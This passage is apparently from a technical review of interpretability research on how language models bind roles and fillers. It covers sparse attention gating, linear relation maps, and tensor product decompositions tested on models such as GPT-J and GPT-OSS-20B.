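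SAE errors can also hide where a mark came from. Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" latent back to latents for 1945 as the end of the war and for the question's mention of that event. But they could not explain how the model recognised the right date, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens. If error nodes similarly obscured the inputs to an agent mark, researchers could learn that a head uses the mark without learning how the model identified the agent.

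Explanations of single prompts don't always yield an accurate general rule either. In one early head, the lists suggested that it links the "1" at the start of a year with the three digits that follow, which would cover 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

### Removing most attention connections

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model to make it easier to trace. It gives each attention connection a gate that is either open or closed. The gate between query qᵢ and key kⱼ opens with probability sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ), and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Further training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target. Whenever the loss is below the target, training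 puts more weight on closing gates.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, and OLMo-7B largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. The remaining circuits were smaller. On a task that involves copying a letter from a repeated sequence, it took 61 heads to explain 90% of the preference for the right answer in the original GPT-2, and nine in the sparse version.

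The team then used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs for both versions of GPT-2. They scored each component's contribution to an edge by recalculating the edge without the paths through that component. Across ten graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs (pairs of token positions in one head, not pairs of latents) and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the components' combined scores. The calculation took minutes per graph instead of hours because closed gates contribute nothing.

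For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original GPT-2. The keys of these heads depended mainly on latents for "opposite" and "large", and the queries on latents for bracketed text. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the findings on Haiku, but in Haiku the "opposite" latents acted through the query. The two models may attend to the adjective in different ways.

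Sparse attention also partly addresses the problem of competing tokens, because whether a gate opens depends only on its own query and key, though the softmax still determines how strong the open connections are. The main drawback is that the graphs explain the modified model, which may not reach its answers in the same way as the original. Training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo-7B was too expensive, so the figures for attribution graphs come only from GPT-2.

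### Following queries, keys and values

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) traces the causes of attention without training SAEs or transcoders. Its method starts from the predicted word and works backwards, distributing credit among earlier parts of the model. At each head, the main version gives equal weight to the query, the key and the value, and passes credit to the heads and MLPs that contributed to each. It needs only one run of the model per prompt.

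They tested the method on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts about who received a gift. Excluding the start-of-text marker, the recipient's name got the most credit in 98% of prompts. This fell to 58% when the method followed only the keys, so queries and values matter a great deal for this task. The method also recovered links that earlier research had found. For example, heads that suppress the giver's name acted on the queries of the heads that copy the recipient's name.

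When Chen and colleagues used the method to trace the model's score for the giver's name relative to the recipient's, the first mention of the giver received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second received 7.3%. The model detects the repetition and begins to suppress the name at the second mention. The first mention also received more credit in all five Pythia models they tested, which had between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters.

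These results show how an earlier head affects later attention, but not what information it contributes. The method assigns credit to whole components, so it doesn't show whether a head changed a query by marking a role or by recording the order of the names. It also tends to give high scores to components that lie on many paths, which makes it hard to find the important links without knowing whether to look at queries, keys or values.

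Other researchers have added attention to the graphs as a new kind of node. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces an attention layer with many simpler units, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that includes these units in graphs of Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of latents that contribute to each unit's attention. However, the units learn their own query and key matrices, so these pairs explain the replacement's attention and may not explain the original model's.

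### Applying these tools to binding

Kamath and colleagues left entity binding to future work, and later studies of binding have mostly used other methods. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, blocked attention from the last token to the object named in a question such as "which box is the medicine in?". Blocking it in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%, and also blocking attention to the token after the object reduced it to 8%. This identifies a route that the binding information takes, but not the features that cause the model to attend to those tokens.

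*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests whether a model gives each entity and its attribute a shared identifier. At the entity named in the question, the researchers subtract the average vector for the first pair and add the average for the second, then check whether the model gives the other entity's attribute. They calculate the averages from half the entities and test on the other half, so success can't depend on the averages including the tested names. Like the role-edit test, this changes a binding directly, but it doesn't trace how the model's heads use the identifier.

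Head loadings could help connect these findings. For "The doctor treated the nurse. The one who gave the treatment was the", researchers could identify the heads that carry "doctor" to the answer, then list the pairs of latents behind those heads' attention scores. If the heads match a query latent for the agent with a key latent that marks the agent, the same pair should select the doctor in "the nurse was treated by the doctor". Moving the agent mark to the nurse's information, on the key side only, should then make the model answer "nurse". In the active sentence, the search for the mark would have to include the tokens after "doctor", for the reason given in the section on query-key pairs.

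## Relations as linear maps from subject to object

Attribution graphs and query-key pairs break a relation into many small steps. Other research describes a whole relation as a single matrix. For "capital of", the matrix turns a model's vector for France into one that makes the model answer "Paris". The matrix only works in one direction, from the country to the city. But it describes facts that the model learned in training, so it doesn't show which of two people in the current sentence is the agent.

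Researchers in this area write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet). The subject is the thing the fact is about, whatever its grammatical role. In "The capital of France is Paris", the subject is France.

### Estimating the map

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, proposed that for many relations, a language model gets from subject to object by an approximately linear step:

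o ≈ Ws + b

For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is the residual stream at "Davis" in an intermediate layer. The vector o is the last layer's output at "the", from which the model predicts the next word. The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician.

The model's real computation from s to o, F(s), passes through many nonlinear layers. Hernandez and colleagues approximated it with slopes. They took eight examples of a relation and calculated the Jacobian Jᵢ of F at each subject's vector sᵢ. Then they averaged:

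W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

The other seven examples come before each prompt to show what kind of answer should follow. The slopes here run through all the later layers, from the subject's position to the end of the prompt, whereas those in a Jacobian SAE cover one MLP at one position.

The team tested each map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often the map's most likely next token matches the model's own, for subjects that were not among the eight examples. Causal success is how often the map can be used in reverse to change the model's answer. Suppose the model answers "trumpet" for Miles Davis, with final vector o, and "guitar" for Cat Stevens, with final vector o′. If the map is right, this change to the vector at "Davis" should make the model answer "guitar":

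Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice, they used an approximate inverse based on W's largest singular values, because the smallest ones mostly add noise.

The average slopes were too small. For example, between the vectors for two countries, the output changed about four times as much as W predicted. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied W by a constant β when measuring faithfulness. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, setting β to 2.25 instead of 1 raised average faithfulness from 43% to 59%. With β = 0, the prediction ignores the subject, and faithfulness was 17%.

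### Which relations worked

The main tests covered 47 relations in GPT-J and counted only facts that the model answered correctly. These are some of the results:

| Relation | Different answers in the dataset | Faithfulness | Causal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Verb to past tense | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Person to instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
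| City to country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Pokémon to its evolution | 44 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Person to father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company to CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

For 48% of the relations, the map matched the model's answer for most subjects. Simpler alternatives, such as adding a constant vector to s or fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples, matched the model's answer less often.

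Linear methods can fail even when the model knows the answers. GPT-J could name the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method predicted more than 6% of its answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that relations with very many possible answers may need a more complicated computation. That fits the results for fathers and CEOs, but it can't be the whole explanation, because past tenses have more possible answers than Pokémon evolutions and much higher faithfulness.

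Causal success was usually higher than faithfulness, so W often contains directions that affect the answer even where the map predicts it poorly. Part of the gap may exist because the team chose the layer and the rank of the inverse that gave the best causal results.

Both measures check only the first token of an answer, which can make a map look better than it is. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B where 91 people had studied. The model's first token was "University" for 54 of them, and a map can match that token without identifying any particular university. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar risk for relations where the model and the map keep repeating the same default answer.

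### Why the map has a direction

PolySAE's product of a "France" latent and a "Paris" latent is the same in either order. A relation map has a direction, since it takes one as input and gives the other as output. Going from cities to countries takes a separate map, which in GPT-J was half as faithful as the one from countries to capitals.

For example, suppose a country's vector has four coordinates. The first two stand for its capital, with (1, 0) for Paris and (0, 1) for Tokyo. The last two stand for its language, with (1, 0) for French and (0, 1) for Japanese. France is then (1, 0, 1, 0) and Japan is (0, 1, 0, 1). The matrix for "capital of" has rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), so it copies the first two coordinates and returns Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. The matrix for "language of" copies the last two. The facts about each country are in its vector, and the matrices only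 select which part to read.

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in this way, and found that small transformers learn to do so. They trained the models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. In models with enough dimensions, a separate linear map for each relation recovered the right answers almost perfectly from the subjects' vectors. They then froze the MLP and replaced the subjects' vectors with ones that encoded new random facts. Without further training, the model correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. The MLP had therefore learned a general way to select an answer by relation, instead of memorising the facts.

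In 78% to 84% of their errors, models with too few dimensions gave an answer that was true of the subject but belonged to another relation, as if answering "French" when asked for the capital of France.

The evidence from large models is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps on three pretrained models, using facts from Wikipedia that each model had learned. In the best layer, the maps ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. This shows that the vectors contain the answers in linear form, but not that the models retrieve them with a linear selector.

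### Maps that extract properties

If each matrix only selects part of a vector, many relations might be able to share one. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by compressing a whole collection of maps. A matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. The team replaced them with a small network of tensors. Its simplest version shrinks the vectors for the subject, the relation and the object with three matrices, then combines the results through a third-order tensor. If the shrunken vectors have 100, 8 and 100 entries, the total is

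4,096 × (100 + 8 + 100) + 100 × 8 × 100 ≈ 932,000

When the network receives a relation's vector, it produces the matrix for that relation.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters did better than the 47 separate Jacobian maps, which had an average faithfulness of 0.41. The comparison favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers, while the Jacobian method used eight examples per relation. On a larger set of 79 relations, the networks averaged 0.42 accuracy on subjects left out of training, compared with 0.30 for always guessing a relation's most common answer. The maps therefore compress well, but much of what the small networks predict may be just the typical answer to a question.

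To find out why compression works, the team applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Three relations concern the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait. Each of their maps worked about equally well on the subjects of the other two, with a faithfulness of around 0.65. The occupation map did better on character traits than the traits' own map. Maps for relations whose answers are countries also formed a group, as did maps for antonyms.

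Some of the overlaps had little to do with meaning. The map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because an adjective and its superlative often begin with the same token. The relations that Christ and colleagues had chosen because they share the property of age did not form the expected group, since the map for one did not work for the others.

They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X" or "gender of X", rather than specific relations. This considerably weakens the claim that a map encodes a relation. If someone was born in Poland and worked in France, a map for "country of X" doesn't distinguish the country of birth from the country of work.

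The networks' results on new relations fit this view. When Christ and colleagues left relations out of training, the networks produced good maps only for those so close to a training relation that the two maps were practically interchangeable. Arithmetic was an exception. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", the networks reached an average accuracy of 0.96 on additions and subtractions of other numbers. A linear network can use the regular order of numbers to work out a missing relation, but most relations between people, places and things probably lack such an order.

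### The part that identifies the relation

The property reading doesn't account for everything. Rohweder and colleagues looked at 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such that a map for "city of X" would not be enough. They split each map's prediction into a subject term, βWs, and the constant b. They then combined the constant for one relation with the subject term for the other, and did the same with two relations about athletes. The table shows how many answers were correct:

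| Relation | Subjects | Own subject term | Borrowed subject term | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

The constant for "capital" still led to 12 capitals when the subject term came from "largest city". So the constant, more than W, seems to identify the relation, while W passes on information about the subject. For Australia, W might raise the scores of Sydney and Canberra by 3 each, and the constant might add 1 to the score of every capital, making Canberra the answer. A map can therefore distinguish closely related questions, but it may do so with little more than a general preference for one kind of answer. The experiment covered only two pairs of similar relations, so W could matter more when relations have less in common.

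Rohweder and colleagues also found that they could predict which relations would have faithful maps by using prompts that don't mention the relation. They gave OLMo-3-7B prompts such as "France is known for" and used slopes to estimate which words the vector for France would promote. Relations whose answers ranked high among these words usually had faithful maps. Across 28 relations, the rank correlation was 0.74, and in six other models it was between 0.43 and 0.69. In three of the seven models, decoding the subject's vector directly with the model's output layer predicted faithfulness at least as well. Both methods suggest that a linear map works best when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector.

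### Relation maps from the whole transformer

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, derive relation maps in a different way. They record a model's attention weights, its normalisation factors and, for each neuron, the ratio of its output to its input. If these numbers stay fixed, the whole transformer is a linear function of its input tokens:

output at position i = Tᵢ₁x₁ + Tᵢ₂x₂ + … + a constant

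Here xⱼ is the initial vector of token j, and the matrix Tᵢⱼ maps this vector to the token's contribution to the output at position i. Together, these matrices form a fourth-order tensor, with two indices for positions and two for coordinates. The tensor treats the attention weights as constants, as attribution graphs usually do, whereas a Jacobian also includes the effect of a small input change on those weights.

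Atad and colleagues made each relation's map by averaging the tensors from three examples. For most of the relations tested in Pythia-1B, these maps matched the model's answers more often than Jacobian maps did. For some relations, such as whether people associate an occupation with the young or the old, both methods did little better than guessing.

In this comparison, Atad and colleagues applied the Jacobian method to the tokens' initial vectors so that both methods had the same input. But Hernandez and colleagues had found that the Jacobian method works much better at intermediate layers, once the model has added information about the subject. The comparison also used a small model and only subjects with the same number of tokens. So the tensor is probably better for describing the path from the first layer to the last, but it is unclear whether it improves on the original relation maps.

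The tensor has a separate matrix for each input position, so for sentences about two people it can show whether an answer came from the first noun or the second. But an average over active sentences such as "the doctor treated the nurse" would include attention weights that select the first noun as the agent. This average would probably select the wrong person if applied to a passive sentence.

### From stored facts to the present sentence

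An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues shows that their maps often return stored facts rather than what a text states. They gave GPT-J prompts that twice repeated a falsehood, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then began the same sentence again. The model gave the true answer 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's map to the last mention of the subject (here, England), the true answer (London) ranked first for 54% of 11,891 prompts. This is useful for detecting when a model's output contradicts facts it has stored, but a method for recovering the relations stated in the text should return Oslo.

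Events cause a more basic problem, because a map returns only one object for each subject vector. That works for capitals, since France always has the same one, but a doctor can treat different people in different sentences. In "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the doctor treated the lawyer", a left-to-right model computes the same vector at "doctor", because it has not yet processed the object. No map from that vector, linear or not, can return the right object in both sentences.

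The input would therefore have to come from a later token, after the model has read the whole event. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by using whole sentences as subjects. The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from a sentence's vector alone, how a model would answer a question about that sentence. For tense and truthfulness, the probes predicted the answers of both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with F1 scores above 0.90. The Jacobian method did similarly well only for truthfulness. Tense depends on the sentence rather than on stored facts, so the probes' success on tense shows that linear maps can read information that the text supplies. But each sentence in these tests has only one tense, whereas an event has several participants, and the map has to return the right one.

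The example of additive matrix binding in the first section shows what such a map could look like. "Cats chase dogs" has the vector (1, 0, 0, 1), and "dogs chase cats" has (0, 1, 1, 0). A matrix for "agent of" that copies the first two coordinates returns (1, 0), or cats, for the first sentence and (0, 1), or dogs, for the second. A matrix for "patient of" copies the last two. These are the same two matrices that extract a country's capital and language. The only difference is that the network has to write the participants into the vector as it reads the sentence, instead of retrieving facts it learned in training. Tensor products of roles and fillers allow a similar readout.

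The examples used for the averages would also have to vary role and word order independently, so that neither the constant b nor the order of the nouns could give the answer. The map would still have to pass the unseen-pairing test. Dawlah and colleagues fitted role directions with a relation-gradient estimator, but they got a separate direction for each person rather than one map from events to their agents.

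The causal test would also need to measure whether changing one role leaves the other unchanged. For "the doctor treated the nurse", researchers could use the inverse of the agent map to replace the doctor with the lawyer. The model should then answer "the lawyer" when asked who gave the treatment, and still answer "the nurse" when asked who received it. Hernandez and colleagues' causal score measures only whether the intended answer changed, so an edit that also replaced the nurse would count as a success.

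## Decomposing activations into roles and fillers

The "agent of" and "patient of" matrices in the last example each extract one participant from a sentence's vector. With role-filler methods, researchers instead write an equation that builds the whole vector from the words in a sentence and the roles they fill, then check how closely a network's real vectors follow it. In one language model, the match was close enough for researchers to move an adjective from one noun to another by editing activations. But they had to specify the roles in advance, and nearly all the evidence comes from inputs built from templates.

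### Binding with products

The equation is a tensor product representation, a method from Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that adds up the outer products of fillers and their roles. It is the role-filler code from the section on tests for binding.

Let cats be (1, 0), dogs (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the two sentences have these matrices:

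| Sentence | Subject product | Object product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | rows (1, 0), (0, 0) | rows (0, 0), (0, 1) | rows (1, 0), (0, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | rows (0, 0), (1, 0) | rows (0, 1), (0, 0) | rows (0, 1), (1, 0) |

The two sums differ even though they use the same four vectors, so the representation passes the role-swap test. It multiplies each animal by a role, whereas PolySAE multiplies the two animals by each other.

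We multiply the sum by the subject vector to find out who is chasing. This step, called unbinding, gives (1, 0), the vector for cats, for the first sentence and (0, 1), the vector for dogs, for the second. Multiplying by the object vector gives the animal being chased.

When the role vectors aren't perpendicular, multiplying by a role vector no longer isolates its filler. Suppose the object role is (1, 1) instead. "Cats chase dogs" then has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying by the subject vector gives (1, 1), a mixture of both animals. To recover the subject, we multiply by (1, −1), whose inner product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. This gives (1, 0), or cats. Such vectors exist as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is only approximate. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation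 of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, noted that the representation saturates gracefully as structures get larger.

As the section on bilinear layers showed, sentences with several clauses also need separate roles for each clause.

### Fitting the equation to a network

McCoy and colleagues tested whether trained networks represent structure in this way, using a method they call DISCOVER. The researcher first chooses a role scheme, which is a rule that assigns a role to every word or symbol in the input. Training then finds the filler vectors, the role vectors, a matrix W and a constant vector b that best approximate the network's activations:

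h ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

W acts on the sum after its entries have been arranged in a single list. It's needed partly because the sum and the activation rarely have the same size. In small networks with 64-dimensional activations, the filler and role vectors had 20 entries each, so the sum had 400 entries, which W had to map to 64. W also allows for a network that uses the same structure in rotated or stretched coordinates.

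The last step is to replace the real activation with the approximation and run the rest of the network. If the output is still right, the equation has captured everything needed for that output. A linear classifier is a weaker test, because it can succeed by finding roles in a small part of the vector.

The equation fits only some sets of vectors. If roles are positions counted from the left, for example, the vector for the list Q M Z, minus the vector for Q S, plus the vector for V S, must equal the vector for V M Z. There is no obvious reason for this to hold in a network that computes a complicated function of its input.

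But the equation describes only the finished vector, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks calculate outer products. Reading each sum in the table above column by column gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), the same vectors that additive matrix binding produced in the first section. So two attention heads, one copying subjects through one matrix and the other copying objects through a second, could produce vectors that fit the equation perfectly. The main older schemes for binding vectors are also special cases of the equation, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses.

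### Lists of letters and vectors at full stops

McCoy and colleagues first trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. They used four kinds of network, including recurrent networks and transformers, and trained ten copies of each for each task. The most successful role scheme defined each letter's role as its position from both ends, such as "second from the left and third from the right". With these approximations, average accuracy was above 0.99 in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 0.973 in the other.

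A scheme that gave every letter the same role did badly on tasks where order matters, as expected. It worked fairly well when the team trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant. The number of roles doesn't explain the results, because a scheme that defined each letter's role by its two neighbours had 729 roles and always did worse than the two-ended scheme, which had 21.

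They then studied seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to Gemma-3-27B, using the vector at a sentence's closing full stop. For each model, they trained a decoder to reproduce the whole sentence from this vector, then gave it DISCOVER's approximation of the vector. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder made no errors with either the original vector or the approximation. Any noun in these sentences could be the subject or the object, so the approximation had to preserve which noun had which role.

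To find out what kind of roles these vectors contain, the team used more varied sentences, including passives, relative clauses and pairs of clauses. They compared roles based on word positions, counted from both ends of the sentence, with roles taken from a grammatical tree. Positions gave much better approximations. To check that this wasn't because the decoder had to reproduce words in order, the team trained new decoders to output the grammatical tree, and positions still did better.

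So the vector at the full stop seems to represent the position of "doctor" in the sentence more clearly than what the doctor did. This fits what Denning and colleagues found for summary vectors in older models. In a passive sentence, some later step would still have to identify the agent.

On these varied sentences, the decoder did better with the approximations than with the real vectors it had been trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B, it reproduced 96% of sentences exactly from the approximations and 71% from the real vectors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors follow the equation imperfectly, and that the approximation is a cleaner version of the same structure. That is plausible, but DISCOVER also has the advantage of starting from the correct words and positions, so its approximation restores any word the model has partly lost by the full stop.

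### Replacing the input in GPT-OSS-20B

The decoder was a new network, so those results don't show that a language model uses the structure. To test this more directly, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and rewriting English sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. They approximated the vectors at every layer for all tokens that could differ between prompts, then had GPT-OSS-20B produce its answer from the approximations.

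The best role scheme used roles based on the structure of the task, such as "second letter in the list called x" or "adjective describing the object". It also assumed that each token's vector contains all the earlier words. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains "poet" in the role "object noun" and "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun". Approximations in which each token's vector contained only that token did worse on all six tasks.

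With this scheme, accuracy was at most 2.36 percentage points below GPT-OSS-20B's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. But on the three language tasks, a scheme based only on word positions did almost as well, so these figures alone don't show that the model represents grammatical roles.

A role scheme can also fit a network well while making distinctions that the network doesn't. If a network tracks only positions from the left, a scheme with positions from both ends will still fit, because training can remove the extra distinctions. McCoy and colleagues did not simplify their role schemes to find the smallest one that worked, so their results support role-filler structure in general more strongly than any particular list of roles.

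### Moving a word to another role

In a role edit, researchers subtract one product from the sum and add another:

h′ = h − W(f ⊗ r_old) + W(f ⊗ r_new)

McCoy and colleagues applied such edits to the real activations of GPT-OSS-20B. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's. The model should then carry out its task as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. These are some of the results:

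| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace one number in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Change which function a program calls | 0.95 |
| Exchange two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

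The first two edits change a filler, and the others change roles. The edits' success is strong evidence that the model uses this structure, because such specific changes would probably fail if the description only correlated with the activations.

Each edit changed the vectors at every token that should contain the word, which for an early word means most of the sentence. When the team edited only the word's own token, replacing fillers worked almost as well, but changing roles worked much less well. A word's identity seems to be stored mostly at its own token, while its role is spread over later tokens too. A dictionary that describes one token at a time could therefore identify every word correctly but miss much of the information about roles.

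The edits might still have worked by changing word positions instead of grammatical roles. To test this, the team found pairs of edits that move a word between the same two positions but change its grammatical role differently:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

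In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place. If the edits changed only positions, the vector calculated for one sentence should also work on the other. For sentences with prepositional phrases, like these, the matching vector worked at least 94% of the time and the other vector at most 7%. For sentences with relative clauses, the other vector worked up to 61% of the time, though always much less often than the matching one. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure and, in some constructions, also on word order.

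This comes closer to editing a binding than most of the experiments in earlier sections, but it doesn't separate the grammatical subject from the agent. The input sentences in the language tasks were active, so the subject was always the agent. Researchers could separate the two by calculating the edit that moves "polite" from patient to agent from active sentences, then applying it to a passive one.

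### Pairs left out of the fit

Even an excellent fit could come from memorised pairs. In the cats and dogs example, each of the four pairs has its own cell in the matrix, so W could map "cats as subject" and "cats as object" to two unrelated vectors. The same can happen whenever the filler vectors have at least one coordinate per filler and the role vectors have at least one per role.

McCoy and colleagues demonstrated this with two artificial networks. In one, the encoder combined random filler and role vectors by the equation. In the other, the encoder had an unrelated random vector for every letter in every position. The team kept both encoders fixed and trained decoders to reproduce the encoded lists, and both networks copied lists almost perfectly. DISCOVER approximated both encoders well when it had seen all the pairs. When the team withheld some pairs, DISCOVER still worked on the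 first network but failed completely on the second.

They ran the same unseen-pairing test on the trained networks, comparing the results with the 1/n! baseline. To discourage memorised pairs, they added a penalty that pushes whole coordinates of the filler and role vectors to zero, so that fillers have to share the remaining coordinates. For full-stop vectors in three language models, accuracy on examples with five withheld pairs was 0.00 without the penalty and between 0.86 and 0.90 with it, compared with a chance level of 1/120. They chose the penalty's strength using these examples, so the figures may be slightly optimistic, but results on separate test examples were also well above chance in all seven language models.

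In GPT-OSS-20B, the decomposition clearly beat the baseline on every task except arithmetic, one of the six. On the arithmetic examples used to choose the penalty, the decomposition got 43% right with two withheld pairs, below chance (50%). Perhaps the model's representation of numbers depends more on their position, or the equation needs a different set of roles for arithmetic.

These tests required even stricter templates. If sentences vary in structure, a noun withheld from the subject role might still appear at the same position in another role, which could reveal part of the answer. The templates therefore tied each grammatical role to one position. As a result, the tests show that the vectors combine words with places in a general way, but not whether those places are grammatical roles or just first, second and third position.

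The networks themselves may still fail on new pairings of roles and fillers. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it appeared as an object. They suggest that a network might learn systematic vectors only for the combinations in its training data.

### Conjunctive latents from a systematic code

Zhang and McCoy used the same equation to build SAEs whose latents are all conjunctive features. They fitted the equation to full-stop vectors from three language models, using sentences such as "the linguist will see the student". They then calculated an encoder row for each noun as subject, each noun as object and each verb, giving 77 + 77 + 5 = 159 latents.

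Each latent combines unbinding with a comparison. First, an approximate inverse of W recovers the matrix M from the activation. Multiplying M by the unbinding vector u for a role gives the filler in that role, and an inner product with f measures how well this matches a particular filler:

z = ReLU(f · Mu)

In the cats and dogs example, the latent for "cats as subject" has f = (1, 0) and u = (1, 0). Its activation is 1 for "cats chase dogs" and 0 for "dogs chase cats". Every step except the ReLU is linear, so the linear steps reduce to a single encoder row and a constant, as in an ordinary SAE.

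The table compares these SAEs with ordinary ones and with SAEs trained on labels for the same 159 pairs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of variance explained, and the second is how often a latent is more active on a sentence that contains its pair than on one that doesn't.

| Model | Ordinary SAE | SAE trained on labels | SAE built from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.971, 94.1% | 0.998, 99.8% | 0.993, 94.9% |
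| OLMo2-13B | 0.984, 94.0% | 0.989, 99.9% | 0.982, 99.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.990, 97.9% | 0.991, 99.5% | 0.985, 99.9% |

The variance figures overstate how well the equation itself fits. On its own, with every pair either present or absent, the equation explained only 64% to 74% of the variance in these models' vectors. The SAEs built from it probably do better because their latents take graded values, computed from the real activation.

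Still, the constructed SAEs have the structure Wattenberg and Viégas predicted with echo features, a dictionary of conjunctive features with an underlying systematic code. "Doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" are separate latents, but both use the same vector for "doctor", and every subject latent uses the same unbinding vector. Researchers could look for this structure in a trained SAE by checking whether its encoder rows factor into shared filler and role vectors.

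The equation also predicted the effects of changing activations. Zhang and McCoy gave the models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the answer is "actor". Researchers usually change the answer to "linguist" by copying in an activation from a prompt about a linguist. Zhang and McCoy instead used the equation to calculate the difference between "linguist as subject" and "actor as subject", then applied that difference to the activation. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the two methods had correlations above 0.999 in all three models. This edit changes only the filler, so it supports the shared subject role but doesn't test whether roles can be swapped.

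### Choosing the roles

All these experiments require a researcher to know which roles to use. That is easy for "the linguist will see the student" but much harder for a newspaper article, where a noun might be a subject, a topic, the source of a quotation and the antecedent of a pronoun. McCoy and colleagues chose to supply the roles so that they could study how networks represent structure without also having to discover the structure. In 2020, Soulos and colleagues had used a version of the method that learns its own roles. They applied it to recurrent networks that turn simple commands into sequences of actions, and introduced the kind of edit later used on GPT-OSS-20B. It's unclear how well learned roles would work on the activations of a large language model reading ordinary text. Even with roles supplied, the GPT-OSS-20B experiments took just over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

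Labels can also lead a method to produce the structure researchers want to find. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves one SAE latent for each relation in a fixed list, such as birth city, employer and university. After ordinary training, a second stage trains the SAE to activate the birth-city latent on questions about where someone was born, and to do the same for the other relations. The remaining latents are free to represent everything else.

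Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 they had trained to answer questions about 1,000 invented people. At layer 6, the latent for the correct relation was the most active of the six for every training question and for 91% of questions with new wording. Adding the direction of another relation's latent changed the answer to match that relation in 85% of cases, although the paper's abstract gives 94.8%. For example, a question about a person's birth date could produce the name of their university. When the swap failed, the answer was still of the right type about three-quarters of the time.

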